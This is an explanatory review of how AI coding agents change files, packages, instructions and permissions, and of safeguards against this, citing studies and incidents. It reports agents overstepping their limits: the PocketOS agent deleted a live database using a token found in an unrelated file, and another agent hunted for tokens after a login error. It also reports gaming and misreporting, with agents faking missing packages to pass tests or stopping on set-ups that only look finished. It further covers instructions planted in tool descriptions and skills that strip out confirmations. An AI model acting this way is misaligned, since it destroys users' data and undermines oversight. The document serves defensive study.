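Developers already have several ways to recover old versions of files, so it's fair to ask why an agent needs another. Zhong and colleagues compare three of the existing methods.

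Git, the standard version-control system, records versions of selected files in a repository. It would show the engineer the patch but not the startup file, which is outside the repository. It also skips files that the project's settings exclude, which often include sensitive ones. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can damage. YoloFS treats Git's own files like any others, so a supervisor can recover a repository even after an agent has wrecked its history, as YoloFS's *Design and implementation* points out.

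Versioning filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take a snapshot of a whole folder tree. A snapshot of the home folder would include the startup file, but it would mix the agent's changes with every other change in the folder, and restoring it could erase the engineer's own work from the same hour. Restoring a ZFS snapshot also discards everything that came after it, including the evidence of what went wrong. People whose disks use another format have to move their data before they can use one of these filesystems.

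Layered filesystems come closest. OverlayFS, part of Linux, keeps the original files read-only and collects changes in a layer on top, so it can hold a session's changes separately before they are applied. But a single layer holds only the combined result, so it doesn't show which command made which change. Adding a layer for each command keeps the changes separate but slows file access. A session can contain hundreds of commands, and in the researchers' tests OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. It also has to copy a large file to rename it.

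Speed matters because people switch off slow safeguards. In a realistic test that involved building and patching the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary filesystem beneath it, apart from 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's research system, added over two minutes to a 20-second build.

### Do agents notice harmful effects when they can see them?

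Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deletes documentation or a packaging script that deletes the source code. In some tasks, the agent could have found the harmful step by reading a short script. In others, the step was behind several scripts or inside a compiled program.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user first in the other. Copilot did the same, but asked in a different task. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked in every task whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but this isn't much protection because the question showed the user the command and not its effects.

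With YoloFS, Claude Code received the list of changed files after each command, with no instruction to look for damage. In eight tasks it recognised the problem and went back to the previous snapshot. In the other three it accepted the harmful change:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.
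- A set-up script replaced two configuration files, one of which held the project's private settings, with production defaults. The agent judged the new contents "safe and expected".
- A program for checking settings reset two files, and the agent took the resets for repairs.

These three tasks are the most informative because the harmful changes resembled the work the agent was asked to do. Widening a storage permission to fix an access error is the same kind of change. YoloFS still held the files in staging, so the researchers count all three tasks as correctable by the user. But a program played the user, so the tests did not measure whether a real person would have rejected the changes.

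Another test of YoloFS used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and its requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests per task and completed every task. Single operations are much simpler than real work, so the result mainly shows that staging doesn't interfere with basic file handling.

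Eleven tasks is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues have since built a set of 102 from the same kind of project. They reproduced the part of YoloFS that the agent uses and ran it in Claude Code with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent reverted something in 66 tasks, close to the original proportion. Damage remained at the end of three of those 66 runs and 33 of the other 36, or 35.3% of all runs, compared with 62.7% for the same model using Claude Code's own automatic approval. The 35.3% counts damage in the staged files before anyone has reviewed them, so a careful supervisor could still reduce it.

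Wu and colleagues argue that an agent should not judge the effects of a command it proposed. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container without network access, then gives a short report of what happened to a separate model, which allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the container and gives the agent the reason. In one case, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the model blocked it because the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The share of harmed tasks fell to 7.8%.

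They also gave each dangerous task a harmless twin, with the same request and command but without the destructive step in the tool's code. This is a direct test of how much the effect adds to the text:

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
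| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious reviewer can prevent most harm without seeing any effects, but only by also blocking a lot of good work. Seeing the effects lets the reviewer tell harmful work from good work. The report also has to be detailed enough. When the researchers removed the changed lines and left only file names and sizes, an overwritten file got past review in ten tasks, up from three. A supervisor who gets only a list of changed files would probably have the same trouble.

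A trial run captures only one execution, so a tool whose behaviour depends on the date or the machine may act differently the next time.

### What file staging cannot hold back

YoloFS covers files. Zhong and colleagues describe protecting databases, web applications and cloud services as a separate problem, and that problem is the larger one in the reporting example.

| Change | Does file staging hold it? | What it takes to undo |
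| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Package and startup line | yes | abort the session |
| 2. Tool connection | yes, it is a file in the home folder | abort the session |
| 3. Wider storage permission | no | a new request to the cloud provider; files overwritten in the meantime need a backup |
| 4. Rented server | no | delete the server; the company still pays for the hours used |
| 5. Patch | until the agent sends the pull request | close the pull request; colleagues may already have copied it |

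Aborting the session could even make change 4 harder to find. If the agent had saved the server's address in a local file, the abort would delete that file and leave the server running. A rule on the file that holds the engineer's cloud credentials gives only crude control. Denying access stops the agent from using the cloud with those credentials at all, and allowing access permits every request they authorize.

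A staging layer around the agent's commands also misses some changes on the machine itself. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) lists what an attempted fix can alter besides files: running processes, local databases and the state of a browser. If a database server was already running when the session began, for example, it writes to the real disk, and the staging layer won't hold those writes. StateFork offers a common way to save and restore whole environments, and *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of running processes together with the files. Both restore an environment under the developer's control, so neither can reverse a change to another company's email server.

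Delaying actions that leave the machine is the closest equivalent to staging them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds messages and calls to outside services in an "outbox" while the agent works. When the task is finished, it checks the whole sequence of steps and either releases or cancels the outbox's contents. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a secret from a log, summarising it and then including it in a chat message. In tests on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, Cordon stopped all of the risky actions, whereas an unprotected agent carried them all out. The researchers designed those workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other work.

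An email can usually wait, because the agent rarely needs the reply to finish its task, but the agent does need the rented server to test the repaired job. *Atomix* (2026) lets reversible actions go ahead and holds irreversible ones until the task is settled. If the task fails, the system compensates for actions already taken, for instance by deleting the server. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) also requires rolling back or compensating for a failed task's effects.

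Compensation needs a correct reverse step for every action, and someone has to decide beforehand which actions are reversible. A system could reasonably class Change 3 as reversible and let it through, because narrowing the storage permission again takes one request. But if the job has already overwritten last month's sales files, narrowing the permission won't bring them back.

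## Tools, packages and instructions that agents add to their own set-up

File staging would have shown the engineer change 2, the new tool connection, as a few extra lines in a settings file. Those lines are easy to read, but it is much harder to work out what they will let an agent do next week.

Self-configuration is a change to what the agent, or a later agent, can do or will be told. The altered `node` command from change 1 counts, because later agents on the laptop will run their programs with it. Change 3 doesn't count as long as only the reporting job can use the wider storage permission, but it would count if an agent could log in as that job. "Will be told" covers text that the harness automatically loads into the model's input, but not a code comment that a later agent might come across. Self-configuration can also be part of the agent's output, as when a pull request edits a file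 of instructions for agents.

There are three kinds:

- **Software packages** are programs and libraries that the agent can run or build on.
- **Tool connections** give the model new actions. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called a server offers the tools. The harness requests a list from the server and receives each tool's name, its inputs and a description in ordinary language, which it passes to the model. When the model calls one of the tools, the harness forwards the call to the server and returns the result.
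- **Instructions** are text that the harness gives to the model. They include project instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, the notes an agent keeps as memory, and skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to match. A scheduled job belongs here too, since it is a stored instruction that starts an agent at a set time, often with nobody watching.

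### What change 2 adds besides a database connection

Suppose the agent wrote these lines, with an invented package name:

```
"sales-db": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "sales-db-connector"]
}
```

The tool connection is also a package, which the `npx` program downloads if the machine doesn't have it, then runs. The `-y` option skips the confirmation question. The lines give no version number, so the laptop gets whichever release is current on the registry, the public server that distributes packages.

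The connector also brings instructions. When the harness starts the connector, it receives the connector's tool descriptions. One might read: "Runs any SQL query. If the nightly files look incomplete, correct the sales table directly." The second sentence does not appear in the settings file, yet a later agent could act on it and start editing the company's sales records. The connector's developers could also reword that sentence in their next release without changing the settings file.

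The instruction is the hardest part to review. The engineer can check the package's version against a database of known vulnerabilities and list the calls the connection accepts, but has no comparable check for a sentence. An instruction can configure an agent as a setting does, but it has no fixed syntax, and its effect depends on the model, the task and whatever else the model has read. The same words can even have opposite effects. For example, "push without confirmation" removes a check when it is a step in a workflow, but listing it under the heading "Never" keeps that check in place.

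### Skills that remove human checks

That pair of examples comes from Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, who studied how the text of skills affects human control. They started from a collection of 3.8 million skill files in public GitHub repositories and kept 1.53 million distinct ones in English. Their method had four steps:

1. They split every skill into units, each a sentence, bullet point, table cell or line of code.
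2. They searched for 36 phrase patterns, such as "without asking" and `--no-verify`, which gave 1.37 million units that might concern oversight.
3. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 of these units, with a language model as independent second coder for 1,000 of them. The labels recorded whether a unit gave an instruction about oversight or only mentioned it, whether it loosened or tightened human control, which of nine mechanisms it used, and any condition attached to it.
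4. They trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to the rest. It matched the human label for 80% of units in a held-out sample.

They found at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of skills, or about 88,000, and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%. The most common loosening instructions used options that suppress prompts, like the `-y` above (33.9%), skipped a confirmation (27.4%) or told the agent to keep going (16.0%). Most loosening instructions (70.1%) applied unconditionally. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that ran shell code, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, and they did not have more tightening instructions to compensate.

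The true counts are probably higher, because in a separate check the phrase patterns caught only about a third of loosening instructions (a very uncertain estimate) and about a sixth of tightening ones. However, the category includes instructions such as "don't stop at the first failure", which may not reduce the supervisor's oversight.

Sanko and Tian conclude that most loosening instructions are conveniences rather than attacks. They become dangerous because people share skills widely, so an instruction that was sensible on its author's test machine can end up on someone else's production server. Sanko and Tian recommend adding conditions, such as "pass `--yes` only in CI" (automated test runs), and fixing the widely copied originals first. In their data, 2.4% of the skill families with loosening instructions account for half of all copies of such skills.

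*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents obey project instruction files, using scripts to check the agents' later code changes. Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. The evidence for any one instruction is limited, because half of them had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and about three in ten of the scripts that the researchers inspected did not test the instruction properly. Still, instruction files are clearly an unreliable way to configure agents, so a supervisor who reads "always ask before deploying" in one can't assume that the agent will ask.

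It is also hard to know where the text came from. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file in 26.3% of them. Nearly a quarter of the changes to these files carried a coding agent's signature. Other software also edits them. In 44 repositories, the development server of the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in a model's training data. The warning is useful, but it means that running a development tool can change what later agents read. Zarzycki also found that 74% of directives give no reason, which makes it hard for a reviewer to decide whether an old one still matters.

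### Which packages agents choose

Agents often write down package versions from memory, which doesn't include versions released after their training data. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran two agents three times on each of 60 coding tasks that never mentioned a package. Among runs where the agent used the expected package, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

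Neither agent declared an outdated version of an npm or Python package, mainly because they used commands that look up the current release. GitHub Actions, a system for automated workflows, has no such command, and both agents declared an outdated version there in all 30 runs. "Outdated" only means older than the latest release, and some of these choices were deliberate, for instance to keep a project working with an old version of Java.

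Vulnerable versions are a more serious problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to answer 1,000 programming questions and state the package versions they used. Depending on the model, at least one version had a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks where the model stated versions. Most of those vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, so the models could in principle have avoided them.

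The rate in real pull requests is much lower. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the package versions that agents added or updated, compared with 1.64% for people. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because one task can involve several packages and agents at work can consult a registry. Agents also introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed far more than they introduced, though people may have received more of the security work. I am less worried by the gap in rates than by how much harder the agents' vulnerable choices were to fix. Of those choices, 36.8% needed a major version upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, compared with 12.9% of the people's.

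Models also invent packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names had been registered, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error and can correct itself, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds.

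### How well agents set up environments

In March 2025, the best method in *EnvBench* (2025) could set up 6.69% of Python projects and 29.47% of Java and Kotlin projects. By September 2026, Pan, Zhang and Zhang reported in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) that Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, set up 71.5% of 200 Python projects, and that their own system, Graph2Env, set up 81.0%. The two studies used different projects and tests, so the numbers show only that agents have improved a lot. The later study counted a set-up as successful if the project's tests would load. In the environments that Claude Code built, only about half of those tests passed on average.

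*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set agents the harder task of preparing a blank machine to run an experiment from a published paper. Five models succeeded on 7.8% to 51.0% of 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped of its own accord and would have left its supervisor with a set-up that seemed finished but didn't work. Often, the agent had checked something easier than the experiment it had to run.

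Sometimes an agent's machine works but nobody can reproduce it. Pan and colleagues required each agent to write a recipe for rebuilding its environment. Claude Code failed on 57 projects, and in 22 of those the recipe would not build. Claude Code had tested the machine it had been modifying, which could contain repairs missing from the recipe. Graph2Env rebuilt everything on a clean machine before it finished, and only one of its recipes failed to build.

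Agents can also fake a missing package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, tested Qwen3.5-Plus in a harness called SetupX. The test projects were built to need a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. In all 16 runs without a rule against faking the package, the agent got the tests to pass, typically by writing a stand-in. It still did so in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt included an explicit rule. The harness usually recorded success.

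The samples are small, but in a simpler harness that Matter built, a direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented fabrication in all 16 runs, which used Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. A prohibition alone left the agent with no acceptable way to finish.

### Countermeasures and what each misses

A **lock file** records the exact version and checksum of every package in a project, including packages that other packages need. Everyone who installs from it gets the same files, and a reviewer can see each change. But if the agent picked a vulnerable version, everyone gets that version. The lock file also doesn't cover the PDF tool from change 1, because the agent installed it for the whole machine. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, but that count would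 also miss any tool an agent installed outside the project.

Sharma and colleagues' system, YUL, intercepts the agent's change to the list of packages, compares each version with the registry and blocks outdated or non-existent entries, giving the agent the latest version where there is one. With YUL, the agents ended on the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs that had started with an outdated one. Ordinary update bots act later, after someone has pushed the old version, by which time the agent may have been running it for hours. Guards that check installations against a malware database let through old releases that the database doesn't flag.

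YUL misses some unusual ways of declaring a package, and DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's messages as an attack because they mentioned releases newer than its training data. The rule is also debatable, because some teams wait a few days before adopting a release so that others can find any malicious code first. YUL would push those teams' agents to the newest version immediately.

An **approved registry** is a company's own package server that holds only vetted packages. If an agent tries to install a package whose name it invented, the install fails because the server has no package by that name. However, researchers may find new vulnerabilities in a package after it is approved, and an agent with internet access may download software from somewhere else. A strict registry can also leave an agent without a package it needs, as in Matter's experiments. Companies should therefore give agents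 a way to request packages, or the agents may write their own imitations.

A **bill of materials** lists the software components in a system and their versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang and colleagues point out that these lists are made after someone has already chosen the versions. They still help a company find where it has an affected package when a new vulnerability becomes public. For an agent-built environment, it's better to generate the list from the running system than from the project's files. A scan of the engineer's laptop could find the PDF tool and the second copy of `node`, which the project files don't mention. It could still miss software on someone else's server that the agent uses through a tool connection, or a stand-in that the agent wrote itself, which has no package record. It would normally leave out instructions. A team could add instruction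 files and tool descriptions to the list, with checksums, but a changed checksum shows only that the text is different.

**Version control for instruction files** shows a reviewer the old and new wording, with a name and date for each change, and makes it easy to restore the old version. It works only for files in the repository. It does not cover the agent's memory or the settings file in change 2, which are in the engineer's home folder, or the tool descriptions, which come from the connector when it starts.

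**Review before first use** means a person examines a new skill or tool connection before an agent can load it. Automatic scanners are of limited help. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners for skills, which found at most 46% of the instructions that loosen oversight, and more than 60% of their alarms were wrong. The scanners even flagged protective instructions such as "do not auto-approve". When the researchers asked the language model behind the scanners about oversight instead of malice, it found 61% of the loosening instructions, and 29% of its alarms were wrong.

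A review at first use also doesn't cover the next release. Of the edits to oversight text that Sanko and Tian found, the most common were new versions of the same skill packs. Some of these versions added an instruction not to announce each commit. Approval should therefore lapse when the text changes.

### When an agent improves its own instructions

Suppose the reporting agent saves this note for later sessions: "Sales files often arrive late. Query the database instead of waiting. Approval requests time out at night, so use the saved credentials." The job then fails less often, and the engineer is pleased. Companies already use this kind of self-improvement. Cursor's Cloud Doctor, for example, rewrites instructions to help later agents.

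There is a good case for letting agents add to their own set-up. The agent has seen every error message, and people rarely write such details down. Restrictions can also block useful changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested safeguards that decided which updates an agent could keep. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

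But an agent's rewritten instructions don't always help. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment in which instruction files written by models slightly lowered task success, while files written by developers slightly raised it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* also found that average performance can rise even when a few sequences of updates leave agents much less capable. An engineer who accepts updates because the average score went up would miss these losses.

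An agent can become less safe even when nothing it stores is harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents saved experience only from harmless tasks in simulated households and on the web. Attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports similar declines in agents that modify their own tools and workflows, and treats it as an open question whether such an agent can stay safe without a human veto. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for coding agents in ordinary use. Reading each new note for dangerous content would not detect it, so a supervisor would have to give the agent the same set of risky requests before and after the updates and compare the results.

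I would separate notes that record facts about the work from notes that change oversight. Agents could save the facts freely, along with the evidence for them, but a person would approve any changes to oversight. A usable test from Sanko and Tian's coding scheme is whether deleting the line would change how much control a person has. By that test, the engineer keeps the sentence about late files and deletes the one about saved credentials. "Query the database instead of waiting" is harder to classify because it is good advice about the job but also sends every later agent to a system the job never needed before.

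## Permissions and credentials: what an agent may do and how that grows

The note telling later agents to "use the saved credentials" would do little damage if those credentials could only read one folder. But in the reporting example they are the engineer's own, so an agent can do almost anything the engineer can in the company's cloud account.

### Able, permitted and intended

An agent is *able* to do whatever would succeed if it tried, given its tools, its credentials and any sandbox around it. It is *permitted* to do what someone with the authority to decide has allowed, through a rule, an answer to a permission prompt or an instruction. It is *intended* to do what its supervisor wants done for the particular task, which is usually much less.

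The word "permission" is slippery here. A cloud permission makes an account able to do something, whether or not anyone responsible decided that it should. Change 3 is a good example:

| | Folders | Rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the job had | the old sales folder | read |
| What the job needed | the new sales folder | read |
| What the agent gave it | `sales-store/*` | read and write |

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any name. If the store holds 60 folders, the job needed one right, to read one folder, and the agent gave it 120, to read and write all of them. If the finance team adds a payroll folder in the spring, the job will be able to read and overwrite that too, without anyone changing its permissions.

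Whether the agent was permitted to do this depends on the standard. If the engineer had once clicked "Yes, and don't ask again" for the company's cloud command-line tool, the harness's own rules permitted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter standard, in which a classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. Under those instructions, asking "can we fix this?" does not authorise any action.

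An agent can also follow every rule and still do something unwanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent was able and permitted to do this, but the interviewee hadn't intended it.

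Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. Another interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that "deny" can rule out either one action or a whole way of solving the problem. An agent denied access to a password file might still look for the password somewhere else.

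### How authority builds up

An agent's authority tends to grow because each addition solves an immediate problem, and nothing later reminds anyone to take it back.

Standing approvals are the most visible case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter, with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. The Python rule covers any program written in Python, so in practice it allows nearly everything, though it looks narrower than a rule allowing any shell command. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches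 to another mode.

An agent also starts with whatever access its user has. An engineer who has changed teams twice may still be able to delete things in all three teams' systems, but never does because the work doesn't require it. An agent running under the same account can delete them too, and may not know which ones matter.

Credentials left on a disk can let an agent do more than its permissions were meant to allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens to try. People tend to overlook the risk of letting an agent read files. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only permissions. But if a file contains a token, reading it may let the agent write to or delete something in another system.

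### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live customer database this way on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The volume held live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

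The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote all this before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it was recovered after two days. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

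Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says that every Railway token had full power over the account and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both may be partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and one made for the test environment could not have touched the live volume. But these tokens only restrict where they can be used, and Crane wanted one that could change domains and do nothing else.

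When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from what is in the conversation. The rules are more informative, because Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. The agent therefore had written instructions against destructive actions but was still able to delete the volume, which it was neither permitted nor intended to do.

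Railway's dashboard had always let people undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by programs took effect at once. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that both now have the 48-hour delay. This is probably the most useful change anyone made, since it works whichever token an agent finds. Customers who want their data gone have to wait two days, which is a small drawback.

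### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The table compares the newspaper's account, as relayed by GeekWire and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, with Amazon's.

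| | Press account | Amazon's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extent | a 13-hour interruption | a brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| What happened | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | an engineer had a role with "broader permissions than expected" |
| Cause | engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention | "user error, not AI error", which could have happened with any tool or by hand |
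| Other incidents | at least the second disruption in recent months involving Amazon's AI tools | no second event at AWS; a spokesperson later said it took place elsewhere in Amazon |

The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and nobody disputes that the engineer's role was too broad. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, summarising the Financial Times, explains that a significant change normally needs approval from several people, but Kiro inherited the engineer's access, which was broad enough for it to make the change without that approval.

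Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't make the agent's involvement a coincidence, as the company told reporters it was. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a more cautious repair would not have involved one. In PocketOS's case the agent broke its instructions, whereas here it seems to have been both able and permitted to delete the environment, though nobody intended it to.

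Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. AI's part in Amazon's outages is still disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a staff meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

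### How carefully people read permission prompts

Amazon says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it takes any action. Crane wants hosting providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Both safeguards depend on a person paying attention when the request arrives.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom also answered detailed questions about permission requests. Of the 115, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, and 62.6% doubted that agents took the actions they claimed to take, so at least 41 people gave both answers. The interviews may explain this overlap. People felt confident about what they could observe, such as the changed code, and much less confident about the rest. "I only understand the output of what it's giving me," one said. Nearly half of the interviewees described their understanding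 as partial or absent, so the survey's 73.0% may overstate how well practitioners understand their agents.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums. Because people seldom overstate their own carelessness, the answers may understate it.

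Salerno and colleagues also cite a reported 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. The figure often comes up in discussions of approval fatigue, in which people who have seen too many prompts approve requests without reading them. It comes from Anthropic's own article about auto mode, a feature the company introduced on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The article gives no sample size, period or method for the figure. In August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%, again without describing the sample.

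Neither figure proves that people are careless, because if 97 of 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful reader approves 97 of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative, though plans may contain more to object to.

Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

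Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. An engineer with a live database might read more closely. Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as easily, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start of a session.

The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped while working for Anthropic's staff, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic recommends that people still review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves.

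Salerno and colleagues warn that a user may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, which also makes past answers less reliable for tools that try to learn the user's preferences from them.

### Yan's experiment with rules written in advance

If people answer permission prompts badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software and who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

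Each participant used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- With user-written rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The rules then applied all day, and five actions outside the categories ran automatically.

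| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

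People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the actions and their order. The 14.5-point gap from automated review did not remain statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

Participants rarely decided in advance what the agent could do. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because three of the categories contained both necessary and unnecessary actions, so "never" would have blocked useful work. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, and "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, though they couldn't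 have known in advance which actions would come up.

The popularity of "ask" explains why the rules did not help, but not why people did *worse* with them. Someone who sets every rule to "ask" gets the same overreach prompts as someone who approves each action. Participants who had written rules did worse because they approved a larger share of the overreach actions that reached them. They approved 133 of 199, or two-thirds, and their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions.

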